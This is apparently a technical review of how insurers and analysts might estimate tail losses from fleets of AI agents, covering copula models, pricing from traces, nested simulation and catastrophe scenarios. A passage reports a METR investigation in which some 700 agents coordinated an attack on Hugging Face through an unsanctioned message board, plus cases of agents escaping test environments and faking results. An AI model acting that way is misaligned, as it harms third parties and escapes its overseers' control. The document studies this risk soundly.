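$$\mathrm{Var}(K/n) = p(1-p)\left[\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right]$$

Adding agents shrinks only the first term in the brackets. With $\rho = 0.25$, even an infinitely large fleet has as much relative scatter as four independent agents.

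### A shared trigger in a simulated fleet

Real common factors vary in strength, and analysts often model them with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint distribution without changing any of them. Each agent keeps its own failure rate, and the copula determines how often failures coincide.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a copula from bank credit models to simulate a fleet of customer-service agents. The authors work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own name, and all their parameters are illustrative. They simulate 500,000 episodes, each a customer session with 12 steps at which the agent could do harm. An attack, such as instructions hidden in text that the agent reads, triggers episode $i$ when

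$$\sqrt{r}\,F + \sqrt{1-r}\,\varepsilon_i < \Phi^{-1}(\pi)$$

Here $F$ is a random number shared by the whole fleet, and $\varepsilon_i$ is one that belongs to the episode alone. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The right-hand side is the level below which such a number falls with probability $\pi$, which Nagaraj and Lee set at 3%. The parameter $r$, set at 0.55, determines how much of the risk is shared. The trigger reaches 3% of episodes on average whatever the value of $r$, but for a given $F$ it reaches a share of

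$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \sqrt{r}\,F}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)$$

When $F$ is at its average, that share is about 0.25%. In the worst 1% of states, it is at least 41%.

In a triggered episode, the chance of a financially harmful action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, which raises the chance of at least one in 12 steps from 4.7% to 91%. The share of the damage that the company can recover falls from 85% to 25%, and the reach of each action grows 2.5-fold. The probability of a catastrophic action, meaning an irreversible transfer with a median of 80,000 dollars, rises from 0.5% to 10%. Nagaraj and Lee don't specify whether this last probability is per episode or per harmful action, but only the second reading fits their results. If 0.5% of ordinary episodes had a catastrophe, ordinary episodes would make up almost half of the worst 1%, but in the simulation 98% of the worst 1% are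 triggered.

The expected financial loss per episode is 1,775 dollars. Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach gives 838 dollars, less than half as much, because this ignores that all three rise together. The 99% VaR is about 17,000 dollars and the ES about 166,000, so the worst 1% of episodes account for more than nine-tenths of the expected loss.

#### The fleet with and without the common factor

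That comparison concerns factors that move together within one episode. Nagaraj and Lee also look across agents, calculating how much capital per agent would cover recoverable losses at the 99% level.

| Fleet | Capital per agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | $2,245 | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | about $39,000 |
| 256 agents sharing one base model | $782 | about $200,000 |

The expected recoverable loss is 59 dollars per agent in every row, but the fleet needs about five times as much capital with the common factor as without it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that sharing a model leaves essentially no benefit from diversification. This overstates their result, because the fleet with the common factor needs 782 dollars per agent, about a third of the 2,245 dollars that a single agent needs on its own. With no benefit from diversification, which would require the agents to fail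 in perfect lockstep, each would still need the full 2,245 dollars.

A short calculation nearly reproduces the 782 dollars without a simulation. Once $F$ is fixed, the agents are independent, so the average loss across a large fleet varies very little. The trigger makes harmful actions 45 times as frequent, multiplies the unrecovered share by five and multiplies the reach by 2.5. Together these raise the expected recoverable loss by a factor of about 560. An overall average loss of 59 dollars then implies about 3 dollars for an ordinary episode and 1,860 for a triggered one. If the trigger reaches 41% of agents, the loss is about 760 dollars per agent, within 3% of the simulated figure. Repeating the calculation for other values of $r$ takes seconds.

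| Shared risk, $r$ | Agents triggered in the 1-in-100 state | Loss per agent, very large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | $59 |
| 0.2 | 17% | about $330 |
| 0.55 | 41% | about $760 |
| 0.8 | 67% | about $1,250 |

A single agent has the same distribution of losses in all four rows, so testing agents one at a time cannot show which row is right. Similarly, when Nagaraj and Lee raised $r$ from 0.55 to 0.8, the risk per episode stayed within all their limits.

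The fleet comparison also leaves out the irreversible transfers. If the $59 and $1,775 figures both describe an episode without safeguards, the comparison covers only about 3% of the expected loss.

The choice of copula also matters. Under a normal copula with $\pi$ at 3% and $r$ at 0.55, if the trigger reaches one agent, any other agent has a 23% chance of being triggered too. If the trigger were a hundred times rarer and $r$ stayed the same, that chance would fall to about 5%, so failures coincide less as they become more extreme. The opposite seems more natural for a faulty update that reaches every customer, and the two-state example at the start of this section would be a better model.

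### When reviewers have too much to check

Human review can become much less effective when many agents fail at once. In the simulation, reviewers check the most suspicious actions up to a fixed capacity and block 90% of the harmful ones they check. Suppose that reviewers in the 1,000-agent example can check 50 actions a day and that each failure produces one harmful action. On a day with ten failures, they block nine harmful actions and one gets through. On a day with 505 failures, they block 45 and 460 get through. An increase of about 50-fold in failures therefore leads to a 460-fold increase in unblocked harmful actions.

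Extra review capacity also brings diminishing returns. In the simulation, the first units of review reduce the 99% VaR by about $4,056 each and the last by $589. Review alone can't push the probability of an unblocked catastrophe below about 6.6 in 10,000 episodes. At that rate, a company with a million sessions a year would have about 660 irreversible losses, and a common factor would bunch many of them together.

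Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against such losses, for example by giving agents no way to make an irrevocable transfer. They prove this in a simplified model, but the proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action. In their simulation, review stops many of them. The simulation supports a weaker claim, that review with limited capacity lets some irreversible actions through, which may be unacceptable at high volume.

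The stress scenarios also changed the attacker while keeping the safeguards fixed. Doubling the trigger rate breached the financial and catastrophe limits, while greater reach mainly affected financial losses. A moderate increase in everything at once breached every limit, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3. A stress test that changes one condition at a time could therefore miss a fairly ordinary coordinated attack.

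### Pricing from agent traces

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for losses from one cause that build up across many policies. They need to estimate it before they can decide how much cover to sell, but the two recent pricing proposals both start from the individual policy.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price each episode from its trace, the log of an agent's tool calls and messages. Fixed rules sort the actions into classes such as reading, writing and deleting, then score each action on five features, including how irreversible it is and how much it could affect. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data can't add to the risk. The rules combine the trace's score with the customer's assets to give a claim probability $p$ and a severity $S$. The expected insured loss is

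$$L = p\,v\,(1-\rho_u)\;E[\min(\max(S-D,0),\,C)]$$

where $v$ discounts for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, $\rho_u$ is the share that the customer keeps, $D$ is the deductible and $C$ the limit. For example, a 100,000-dollar loss with a deductible of 10,000 and a limit of 50,000 leads to a payment of at most 50,000. If the claim probability is 1%, $v$ is 0.9 and the customer keeps 20%, the expected insured loss is 360 dollars. The premium adds a margin to this and a further charge proportional to the 95% ES.

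On a simulated portfolio, pricing from traces reduced the average error to $569 per episode, from $17,700 when everyone using the same product paid the same price. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. These results show how much customers can differ, but they are weak evidence of accuracy against real claims, which don't yet exist in any quantity, because the simulation's "true" losses came from the same kind of rules as the prices. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by the rules, which supports the view that the rules are plausible. On 5,000 real coding traces, though, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

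Xu and colleagues also used the traces to decide which actions needed review or a sandbox. This reduced the 95% ES on 1,000 real coding traces by 72%, though the dollar values still came from the rules.

A trace contains no information about how many other customers will fail on the same day. The charge for tail risk uses the ES of a single policy, so it is the same for an independent fleet and a highly correlated one. Xu and colleagues handle shared failures in a separate formula. If a model-wide failure occurs with probability $q$, the variance of the average loss across a very large portfolio approaches

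$$q(1-q)\,\bigl(E[Y^{\mathrm{sys}}] - E[Y^{\mathrm{id}}]\bigr)^2$$

where $Y^{\mathrm{sys}}$ is a policy's loss during such a failure and $Y^{\mathrm{id}}$ its loss otherwise. With the figures from the first example, this is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5², the same minimum variance as before. They recommend limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support for this part of the risk. They don't estimate $q$, and their theorem on how many traces an insurer needs assumes independent episodes. If many episodes share a model failure, the insurer has learned much less than the number of traces suggests.

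### Severity, probability and usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler formula. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts for the system's design and the customer's sector, multiplies by a loading for accumulation risk, and divides by one minus the profit margin. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the many co-authors include people from insurers, universities and AI developers.

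Insurers would estimate severity from past incidents, including comparable ones without AI, and from red-teaming to find how bad a failure could get. Until they have enough claims, they would estimate probability from tests of the system under expected conditions. They would measure exposure by actual usage, such as the number of model calls, because two firms of the same size can use agents very differently. They could update all three estimates whenever a model changes, which is an advantage over tables of past claims.

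For the invented deployment with 365 million requests a year, an expected loss of 18,250 dollars and a 10% profit margin would give a premium of about 20,300 dollars before any adjustments. An accumulation loading of five would raise it to about 101,000 dollars. Trout and colleagues describe accumulation as the most uncertain part of the price, and their formula doesn't include a method for setting the loading. The choice matters because, in Nagaraj and Lee's fleets, the capital needed is about 2.6 times the expected loss when the agents are independent and 13 times when they share a model. Unless the insurer estimates severity and probability jointly, multiplying their averages also repeats the mistake that turned 1,775 dollars into 838.

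The proposal identifies where accumulation could come from. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services agents run on. A court ruling could also raise the cost of many claims at once. Most application developers reduce the risk by keeping a backup model from another provider, and frequent updates limit how long any one flaw lasts. But switching to a backup helps far more with an outage than with a harmful action an agent has already taken.

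For now, insurers mostly avoid the problem by excluding failures of upstream models and keeping limits low. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for model errors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. The article also cites the broker Aon's figure that over 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither include nor exclude it. An insurer with many such policies could build up a large exposure to AI risk without having priced any of it.

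### Where the $100 billion figure comes from

In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reported an estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause around 100 billion dollars in direct damage and trillions in wider economic losses. In the primary source, a proposal by Trout and colleagues, the 100 billion is an assumption. They say that a disaster directly costing "some hundred billion dollars" could reduce US output by several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI.

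They attach no probability to the 100 billion and don't calculate it from a number of failures and a cost for each. For the trillions, they cite two studies of hypothetical cyber disasters, a Cambridge scenario from 2014 and a Lloyd's scenario from 2015 about an attack on the US power grid. Both predate today's AI agents. They do explain how they estimated the 200 billion dollars of US output that poor insurance might cost over a decade. They scaled an International Monetary Fund forecast up and down using an index of how ready the country is for AI.

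A stress scenario can use a hypothetical loss, for instance to test which insurers would survive it, but a tail estimate also needs a probability. A $100 billion disaster would add $100 million to the expected annual loss if its annual probability were one in 1,000, and $1 million if it were one in 100,000. PYMNTS also reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance.

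### 700 agents in one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents used an unsanctioned shared message board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated on site at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports METR's finding that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

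If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The actual number is 200 standard deviations higher. That rules out independent agents with a 1% chance each, but the count would also fit independent agents with a 58% chance each. The messages are better evidence of dependence because they show agents influencing one another.

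Such influence is closer to contagion than to the shared trigger in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, where the agents never communicate. In the simplest model of an epidemic, 58% of a large population becomes infected if each infected member infects 1.5 others on average while everyone is still susceptible. Closing the message board would limit contagion but would not fix a flaw in a model that all the agents share. In a later section on contagion, Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents which defer to each other more under stress can create a common factor without any outside shock.

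We can't estimate a dependence parameter from one event, even if the copula is the right model. For an assumed average rate of 1%, the table shows how rare a state of the common factor would have to be for 58% of agents to join.

| Shared risk, $r$ | Probability of a state at least this bad |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1 in 400,000 |
| 0.55 | about 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.8 | about 1 in 300 |

The incident is compatible with all three rows, but an insurer would need very different amounts of capital for each. To choose among the rows, analysts would need to know how many comparable groups of agents had run without trouble. They would also need to count the groups in which only a few agents misbehaved, which are less likely to make the news.

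Lists of incidents don't show how often agents fail together. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These are different kinds of failure, and the count leaves out runs in which nothing happened. A developer could collect much better data by recording how many agents were active in each batch, which model and tools they shared, and how many failed, even when none did.

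## Cheap loss models fitted to a few full runs

In Nagaraj and Lee's fleet, a formula gives the average loss for any state of the common factor. A more realistic loss model would have no such formula, so an analyst would have to estimate the average by nested simulation. The outer step draws scenarios, such as a year in which an exploit spreads while a filter is down. The inner step runs the loss model many times within each scenario and averages the results. *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017) gives the example of 1,000 scenarios with 1,000 inner runs each, a million runs in all.

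Banks and insurers have the same problem because they hold contracts that they can value only by simulation. They have found ways to use fewer inner runs, share runs between scenarios, and replace most runs with a surrogate, a model that takes little compute and is fitted to a few full runs.

### Fewer inner runs per scenario

With few inner runs, the average loss in each scenario is noisy. The noise lifts some ordinary scenarios above the loss threshold and drops some extreme ones below it. Since scenarios just below a high threshold outnumber those above it, the estimated probability of a large loss is usually too high. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, show that this bias is roughly proportional to $1/N$:

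$$\alpha_N \approx \alpha + \frac{\theta}{N}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true probability, $N$ is the number of inner runs per scenario, and $\theta$ is a constant that depends on the noise and on the shape of the loss distribution near the threshold.

They illustrate this with a portfolio of 100 positions whose losses follow a normal distribution, so the exact answer is known. When the true probability is 1%, the average estimate is 4.6% with one inner run per scenario and 1.09% with 32. The relative bias is larger further into the tail. At a true probability of 0.1%, the estimate with 32 inner runs is about 16% too high.

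More inner runs reduce the bias, and more scenarios reduce the scatter. The best number of inner runs per scenario grows only as the cube root of the total number of runs. In this portfolio, the best use of a million runs is about 55 in each of 18,000 scenarios, rather than 1,000 in each of 1,000 scenarios.

Gordy and Juneja also cancel most of the bias with the jackknife. They estimate the probability with all $N$ inner runs, then with each half of them. Halving the runs doubles the $\theta/N$ bias term, so subtracting the average of the two half estimates from twice the full estimate removes it. With 32 inner runs, this cut the bias from 0.09 percentage points to −0.003. It also raised the variance, so the analyst needs about 50% more scenarios for the same scatter.

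Many scenarios are so far from the threshold that a rough average is enough to classify them. In *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011) therefore add inner runs one at a time, each to the scenario where another run should change the estimated probability most. In their experiments, this method performed up to a hundred times better than competing ones.

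### Sharing runs between scenarios

Least-squares Monte Carlo uses regression to combine information from different scenarios. Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, used it to estimate what an option holder can expect to gain by waiting instead of exercising now. For a loss model, the analyst runs each scenario once or a few times and fits a curve that predicts the loss from features of the scenario. Each result is noisy, but the curve averages the noise across scenarios.

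*Risk Estimation via Regression* (Broadie, Du and Moallemi, 2015) shows that a large budget is best spread over as many scenarios as possible, with one inner run in each. The mean squared error then falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs, as in ordinary sampling, until it reaches a floor. The floor exists because the chosen curve can't match the true loss exactly.

For example, suppose the loss is $e^x$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The best-fitting quadratic has the right average and explains 87% of the variance. At the level of $x$ that only one scenario in 1,000 exceeds, the quadratic predicts a loss of 13.8, but the true loss is 22.0. Adding a cubic term raises the prediction to 19.4. Broadie and colleagues recommend adding features or giving more weight to the scenarios that matter for the risk measure, but they acknowledge that measuring the remaining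 bias in a particular problem is impractical.

Multilevel Monte Carlo, which Giles introduced in *Multilevel Monte Carlo path simulation* (2008), combines rough and precise calculations. If $g_0$ is a rough estimate and $g_1, \dots, g_L$ are increasingly precise ones, then

$$E[g_L] = E[g_0] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} E[g_\ell - g_{\ell-1}]$$

The analyst computes $g_0$ in many scenarios and the more compute-intensive differences between neighbouring levels in only a few. This saves work when the levels nearly agree, because the differences then have a small variance.

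A loss threshold makes this harder because a tiny change in the estimated loss can move it from below the threshold to above it. *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (Giles and Haji-Ali, 2018) compares how quickly the computational work grows when estimating the probability of a large loss.

| Method | Extra work for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|
| Nested simulation, equal inner runs | 1,000 times |
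| Nested simulation, more inner runs near the threshold | about 320 times |
| Multilevel, equal inner runs within each level | about 320 times |
| Multilevel, more inner runs near the threshold | 100 times, plus a slowly growing factor |

Expected shortfall (ES) is easier to estimate, since multilevel sampling reaches the 100-fold rate for it even with equal inner runs. For probabilities and VaR, *Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations* (Boumezoued, Cherchali and colleagues, 2025) proposes better settings for realistic budgets and tests them on life-insurance capital.

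### A surrogate for an insurer's balance sheet

*Approximation of stochastic insurer balance-sheet results using signatures of economic scenarios* (Andrès, Boumezoued and colleagues, 2026) replaces most runs of the loss model itself. The full model follows a life insurer for 50 years through changing interest rates, share prices and credit conditions. It has to work through the years in order because what the insurer pays its customers depends on earlier gains. The 2,000 full runs took about three hours on one computer, and an insurer testing many stressed balance sheets has to repeat such a calculation for each one.

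The surrogate predicts the result of a run from the path signature of its scenario. A signature is a list of integrals that summarises how several quantities moved and in what order. For quantities $X^1, \dots, X^d$, with time added as another quantity, each term has the form

$$\int_{0<t_1<\cdots<t_n<T} dX^{i_1}_{t_1}\cdots dX^{i_n}_{t_n}$$

where $n$ is the order of the term. First-order terms record the total change in each quantity. Second-order terms show which quantity moved first. Suppose $A$ and $B$ both rise from 0 to 1. If $A$ finishes rising before $B$ starts, $\int A\,dB$ is 1 and $\int B\,dA$ is 0. If $B$ rises first, the two values swap, although the total changes are the same. With enough terms, a weighted sum can approximate any continuous function of a path as closely as desired, at least over a suitably limited set of paths. Ordinary linear regression can therefore fit the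 weights.

Andrès and colleagues first reduced each scenario from 386 quantities to ten. A surrogate with terms up to the fourth order still had 14,641 weights to fit from 1,400 full runs, so they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The surrogate took seven seconds to fit and explained 94.6% of the variance on the other 600 runs. The best neural network explained 96.4% but took two and a half hours to train.

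They then ran both models on 10,000 new scenarios. The surrogate explained 94.9% of the variance, and its average error was −4.41 in the model's units, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.64 to 1.81. The interval includes zero, so there was no clear bias in the average. But its width implies that errors in individual scenarios had a standard deviation of about 320 and nearly cancelled out when averaged.

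The insurer needs the average to calculate value in force, the expected discounted profit from its existing policies. Its capital requirement depends on how far that value could fall under bad market conditions, and the researchers' other test is more relevant to that. They randomly changed the scenario generator's parameters 50 times and, each time, compared the surrogate with 1,000 full runs without refitting it. They conclude that the surrogate stays accurate under moderate changes, but they leave more severe market stresses for future work.

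### Why a correct average can hide a bad tail

Andrès and colleagues also say that the surrogate reproduces the tails of the profit distribution, but they support this with plots and give no error for VaR or ES. Readers can't infer those errors from the average error or the share of variance explained.

Suppose losses have a standard deviation of 10, and a surrogate explains 95% of their variance. All of the unexplained variance could come from a single kind of catastrophe that adds 70 to the loss in one scenario in 1,000. A regression that missed it would add 0.07 to every prediction to compensate, so the average would still be correct. A test on 600 scenarios would have a 55% chance of including no catastrophe. A test on 10,000 would include about ten, but the analyst would notice them only by looking at the largest errors individually.

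A surrogate can also understate the tail without missing any particular kind of loss, because least-squares predictions vary less than the true losses. If both follow normal distributions and the surrogate explains 95% of the variance, only 0.076% of its predictions exceed the true one-in-1,000 loss, instead of 0.1%. Noise from too few inner runs usually has the opposite effect, so an analyst who uses both shortcuts can't assume the error goes in a particular direction.

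#### Correcting the average

An analyst can correct the surrogate's average with a few extra full runs. If $f$ is the full model and $g$ the surrogate, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(z_i)-g(z_i)\right]$$

where the $M$ scenarios $x_j$ and the $n$ scenarios $z_i$ are separate random samples. This is the multilevel sum with only two levels. It is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, provided that the analyst didn't use the $n$ full runs to fit the surrogate.

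Suppose the outputs of the surrogate and the full model each have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.95. The difference between them has a variance of 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.95 × 100 = 10. With 100,000 surrogate runs and 100 full runs, the variance of the estimate is 100/100,000 + 10/100 = 0.101. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 990 full runs to reach the same variance.

The same formula can estimate a tail probability if $f$ and $g$ record only whether the loss exceeds a threshold. But there is a 90% chance that 100 random full runs include none of the worst 0.1% of scenarios, which would leave the correction without any tail losses from the full model. The surrogate's ranking isn't enough to identify those scenarios either. If the two models' losses are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, about 41% of the full model's worst 0.1% of scenarios fall outside the surrogate's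 worst 0.1%.

### Choosing full runs near the tail

Under the same assumptions, widening the selection to the surrogate's worst 1% of scenarios includes over 99% of the full model's worst 0.1%. An analyst could rank 100,000 scenarios with the surrogate, then run the full model on 80 of the worst 1,000 and on 20 spread over the rest. The 80 runs would contain about eight cases from the full model's worst 0.1%, while random sampling would take about 8,000 full runs to find as many. To estimate the overall probability of failure, the analyst weights the failure rate in each group by that group's share of all scenarios.

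This works only if the surrogate predicts at least fairly high losses for dangerous scenarios. If the catastrophe in the earlier example were unrelated to anything the surrogate measures, the 100 selected runs would still contain only 0.1 catastrophes on average. The 20 runs outside the worst 1% are meant to catch such cases, but 20 is far too few for an event that happens once in 1,000 scenarios. The importance-sampling estimates had the same weakness when the proposal model missed a kind of harm.

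The choice of risk measure also affects how much precision the full runs need. *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* reports that ES estimates are fairly robust to misclassifying a few borderline scenarios, because ES averages over the whole tail. VaR depends on the losses right at the boundary, so it benefits more from extra runs there.

### Generating more catastrophes

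Insurers also have few examples of extreme weather, and some catastrophe modellers now use generative AI to simulate more. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes a model from Fathom, a subsidiary of the reinsurer Swiss Re. Fathom trained a diffusion model, a type of AI often used to generate images, on roughly 1,000 years of simulated climate. The model then generated tens of thousands of years of weather under the climate projected for 2030. A second model refines the results from grid cells of 100 by 100 kilometres to cells of 10 by 10, which are small enough to show patterns of rainfall.

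Generating extra years with a fitted model can make a loss estimate much less noisy, but those years are not independent evidence about the tail. A thousand years of training data contain about five years from the worst 0.5%. A sample of 50,000 generated years contains about 250 such years, but their severity still depends on what the model learned from those five and from milder weather. There is also a 37% chance that the training data contain no one-in-1,000-year event.

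Generated events can also be physically impossible. Fathom's scientific director, Oliver Wing, warns that "you can hallucinate some absolute slop using these techniques". Researchers can check a sample of the generated storms with a physical model, just as they check a surrogate with full runs. These checks can remove impossible storms, but they can't show whether the remaining ones occur with the right frequency.

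Commercial incentives could make underestimates of losses more likely to persist. One modeler told the Financial Times that insurers will generally buy the model that gives a lower loss estimate, because it lets them do more business.

### What a surrogate for AI agents would need

A surrogate for losses from AI agents would need scenarios that describe what drives those losses, such as the number of attacks each day, which safeguards are working, and how many agents share a model. Signatures might suit this kind of input because the order of events matters. An exploit that spreads before developers release a fix does more damage than one that spreads afterwards, even if the number of attacks is the same. The analyst would also need a simulator that runs the agents through each scenario and puts a cost on what they do.

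A full run would have to cover many agents at once for the correction to save much work. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents, where failure rates jump on bad days, even a surrogate that gave each day's exact failure probability would have a correlation of only 0.5 with one agent's outcome, because so much depends on chance. Its correlation with the share of the fleet that fails would be above 0.99. But 100 full runs of that fleet would mean 100,000 agent runs, which at ten hours each would take about 114 years of running time, compared with three hours for the insurer's 2,000 runs.

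Only about one in 100 random scenarios would be a bad day, so the analyst would have to stage bad days. Those runs could show how large the losses are on a bad day, but the analyst would still need other evidence of how often bad days occur.

If only the traffic changes, the same surrogate can process the new scenarios, as in the insurer study's test with altered market conditions. But a new model version or safeguard changes the loss that the surrogate must predict for a given scenario. Andrès and colleagues haven't tested the equivalent change for an insurer, such as new management rules.

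An old surrogate can still be useful after a model update if the analyst corrects it with full runs of the new version. The table shows how the value of those runs depends on the correlation between the old surrogate and the updated model, with 100,000 surrogate runs and a standard deviation of 10 for both.

| Correlation | Direct Monte Carlo runs that 100 full runs replace |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 4,800 |
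| 0.95 | about 990 |
| 0.80 | about 250 |
| 0.50 | about 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the surrogate saves nothing and needs refitting. The analyst can estimate the correlation from the new full runs after each update. The tail needs a separate check, because the new version may cause extreme losses in scenarios that the old surrogate ranks as harmless.

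## Scenarios with no loss history

Analysts can't assign a probability to a kind of loss that nobody has thought of, or build a loss model or a surrogate for it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic losses from frontier AI is an incomplete list of catastrophes.

Regulators who worry that a new drug could damage the liver already know what liver damage looks like, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. AI developers often still need to work out what harms their systems could cause. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

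When a scenario has no loss history, analysts tend to rely on other past events. Carpenter and colleagues follow the essayist Nassim Taleb in calling this the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. That belief is wrong even if the risk stays constant. If each year's worst loss is drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a 50% chance that the next ten years will include a loss larger than any in the past ten. New AI capabilities could make past events an even less reliable guide.

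### How dark speculation works

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those known only to God. They use the term "dark speculation" for a repeated exercise that identifies events in the last group before they happen.

An agency, such as an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed scenario of one catastrophe. A separate community of underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimates the catastrophe's probability over a stated period and the loss if it happens. They also update their estimates for events that have occurred. The agency then combines the figures into a running estimate for everything observed or imagined so far. It publishes this estimate and the scenario for decision-makers, then writes the next scenario.

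In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases the agent on the New York subway, exposing 5,000 people in the contaminated cars. That number gives underwriters a basis for estimating the loss. A good scenario also includes a point at which someone could have prevented the harm. Here that point is when the terrorist asks the model for help, because a monitoring system could report the request to security agencies.

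Detail helps underwriters much less in estimating a scenario's probability. Each added detail makes that exact scenario less likely, and an attack on five particular subway lines on a particular morning has a probability close to zero. Underwriters have to price a whole class of similar attacks, and Carpenter and colleagues do not say which details underwriters need for that.

### The Lévy model

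The paper models losses as a Lévy process, a random process whose changes over separate periods are independent and follow the same rules throughout. For a category of risk $k$, such as biological attacks, the running balance after time $t$ is

$$X_k(t) = \alpha_k t + \sigma_k w(t) - \sum_{n=1}^{N_k(t)} Z_{k,n}$$

The first term is a steady trend. The second adds small fluctuations, with $w(t)$ normally distributed around zero. The sum subtracts the losses from catastrophes, where $N_k(t)$ is the number of catastrophes so far and $Z_{k,n}$ is the loss from the $n$-th. Speculation concerns only this sum.

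If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of $\lambda_k$ a year and the mean loss is $\xi_k$, the expected loss is $\lambda_k \xi_k$ a year. A 10-billion-dollar catastrophe once a century has an expected loss of 100 million dollars a year. Analysts can estimate the rate of events that have happened by dividing the number of events by the years of observation, but the underwriters have to supply both the rate and the loss for imagined events.

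### Why work on several categories in parallel

Consider an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically but might think of category $k$ anyway, with probability $\pi_k$. This analyst's estimate includes $\lambda_k\xi_k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and nothing otherwise, so on average it includes $\pi_k\lambda_k\xi_k$. Averages add, so the expected shortfall over $K$ categories is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-\pi_k)\,\lambda_k\,\xi_k$$

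Carpenter and colleagues name four possible categories: disruption of critical infrastructure, attacks on energy systems, biological risks and military escalation. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has an expected loss of 100 million dollars a year and that the analyst has a 25% chance of thinking of each. On average, the analyst's estimate will fall short of the 400 million dollar total by 300 million. Speculating about biological risks alone reduces the average shortfall to 225 million, and speculating about all four categories removes it. The categories are added separately, so a better bioweapon scenario doesn't improve the estimate of losses from power cuts. More rounds on the same category may also add less if the later stories resemble the earlier ones.

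This result is weaker than it looks, because the shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimates, not the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the underwriters' loss figures average zero. If the estimates in the example were ten times too high, the process would produce a figure of 4 billion dollars a year, which is 3.6 billion too high. An analyst who had thought of none of the four categories would estimate zero, which is only 400 million too low.

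The formula also covers only the expected loss, which is the same whether or not the categories are independent. The paper acknowledges that real catastrophes may cluster or spread between sectors and says its core insight still holds. That is true of the expected loss but not of the tail, as with agents that share a model. If ten categories each have a 1% chance a year of a 10-billion-dollar loss, the 0.5% VaR is 10 billion dollars when they are independent and 100 billion when a single cause always triggers all ten. Underwriters who price one scenario at a time provide no information about which case applies.

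### Why keep writers and underwriters apart

People who write scenarios can always make them more frightening. Suppose underwriters expect a $10 billion catastrophe once in 1,000 years, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. The scenario's writers then raise the loss to $1 trillion.

| Rate the underwriters assign to the larger version | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | $1 billion |
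| 1 in 100,000 years | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 years | $1 million |

If the underwriters keep the old rate, the exaggeration raises the expected loss a hundredfold. To prevent this, they have to lower the rate as the claimed loss $z$ grows. The expected loss is $\lambda(z)\,z$, and its derivative is $\lambda(z) + z\lambda'(z)$, which is negative only when

$$-\frac{z\,\lambda'(z)}{\lambda(z)} > 1$$

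In other words, each 1% increase in the claimed loss has to lower the rate by more than 1%. (The condition printed in the paper can't hold, because it requires a negative quantity to exceed a positive one, but this seems to be what it is meant to express.)

People who have just written a catastrophe scenario are unlikely to discount it that heavily. Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the groups independent because underwriters who had no part in the writing can be more sceptical. But they assume, without presenting evidence, that the underwriters will be sceptical enough.

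Too much scepticism would bring back the Lucretius problem. Underwriters learn largely from past claims, and a rule that discounts larger scenarios more heavily would discount the largest real threats most. For some hazards, rare giant events account for most of the expected loss. Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters protects against writers who exaggerate, but it can't show whether the underwriters' discount is right.

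### The precedent in terrorism insurance

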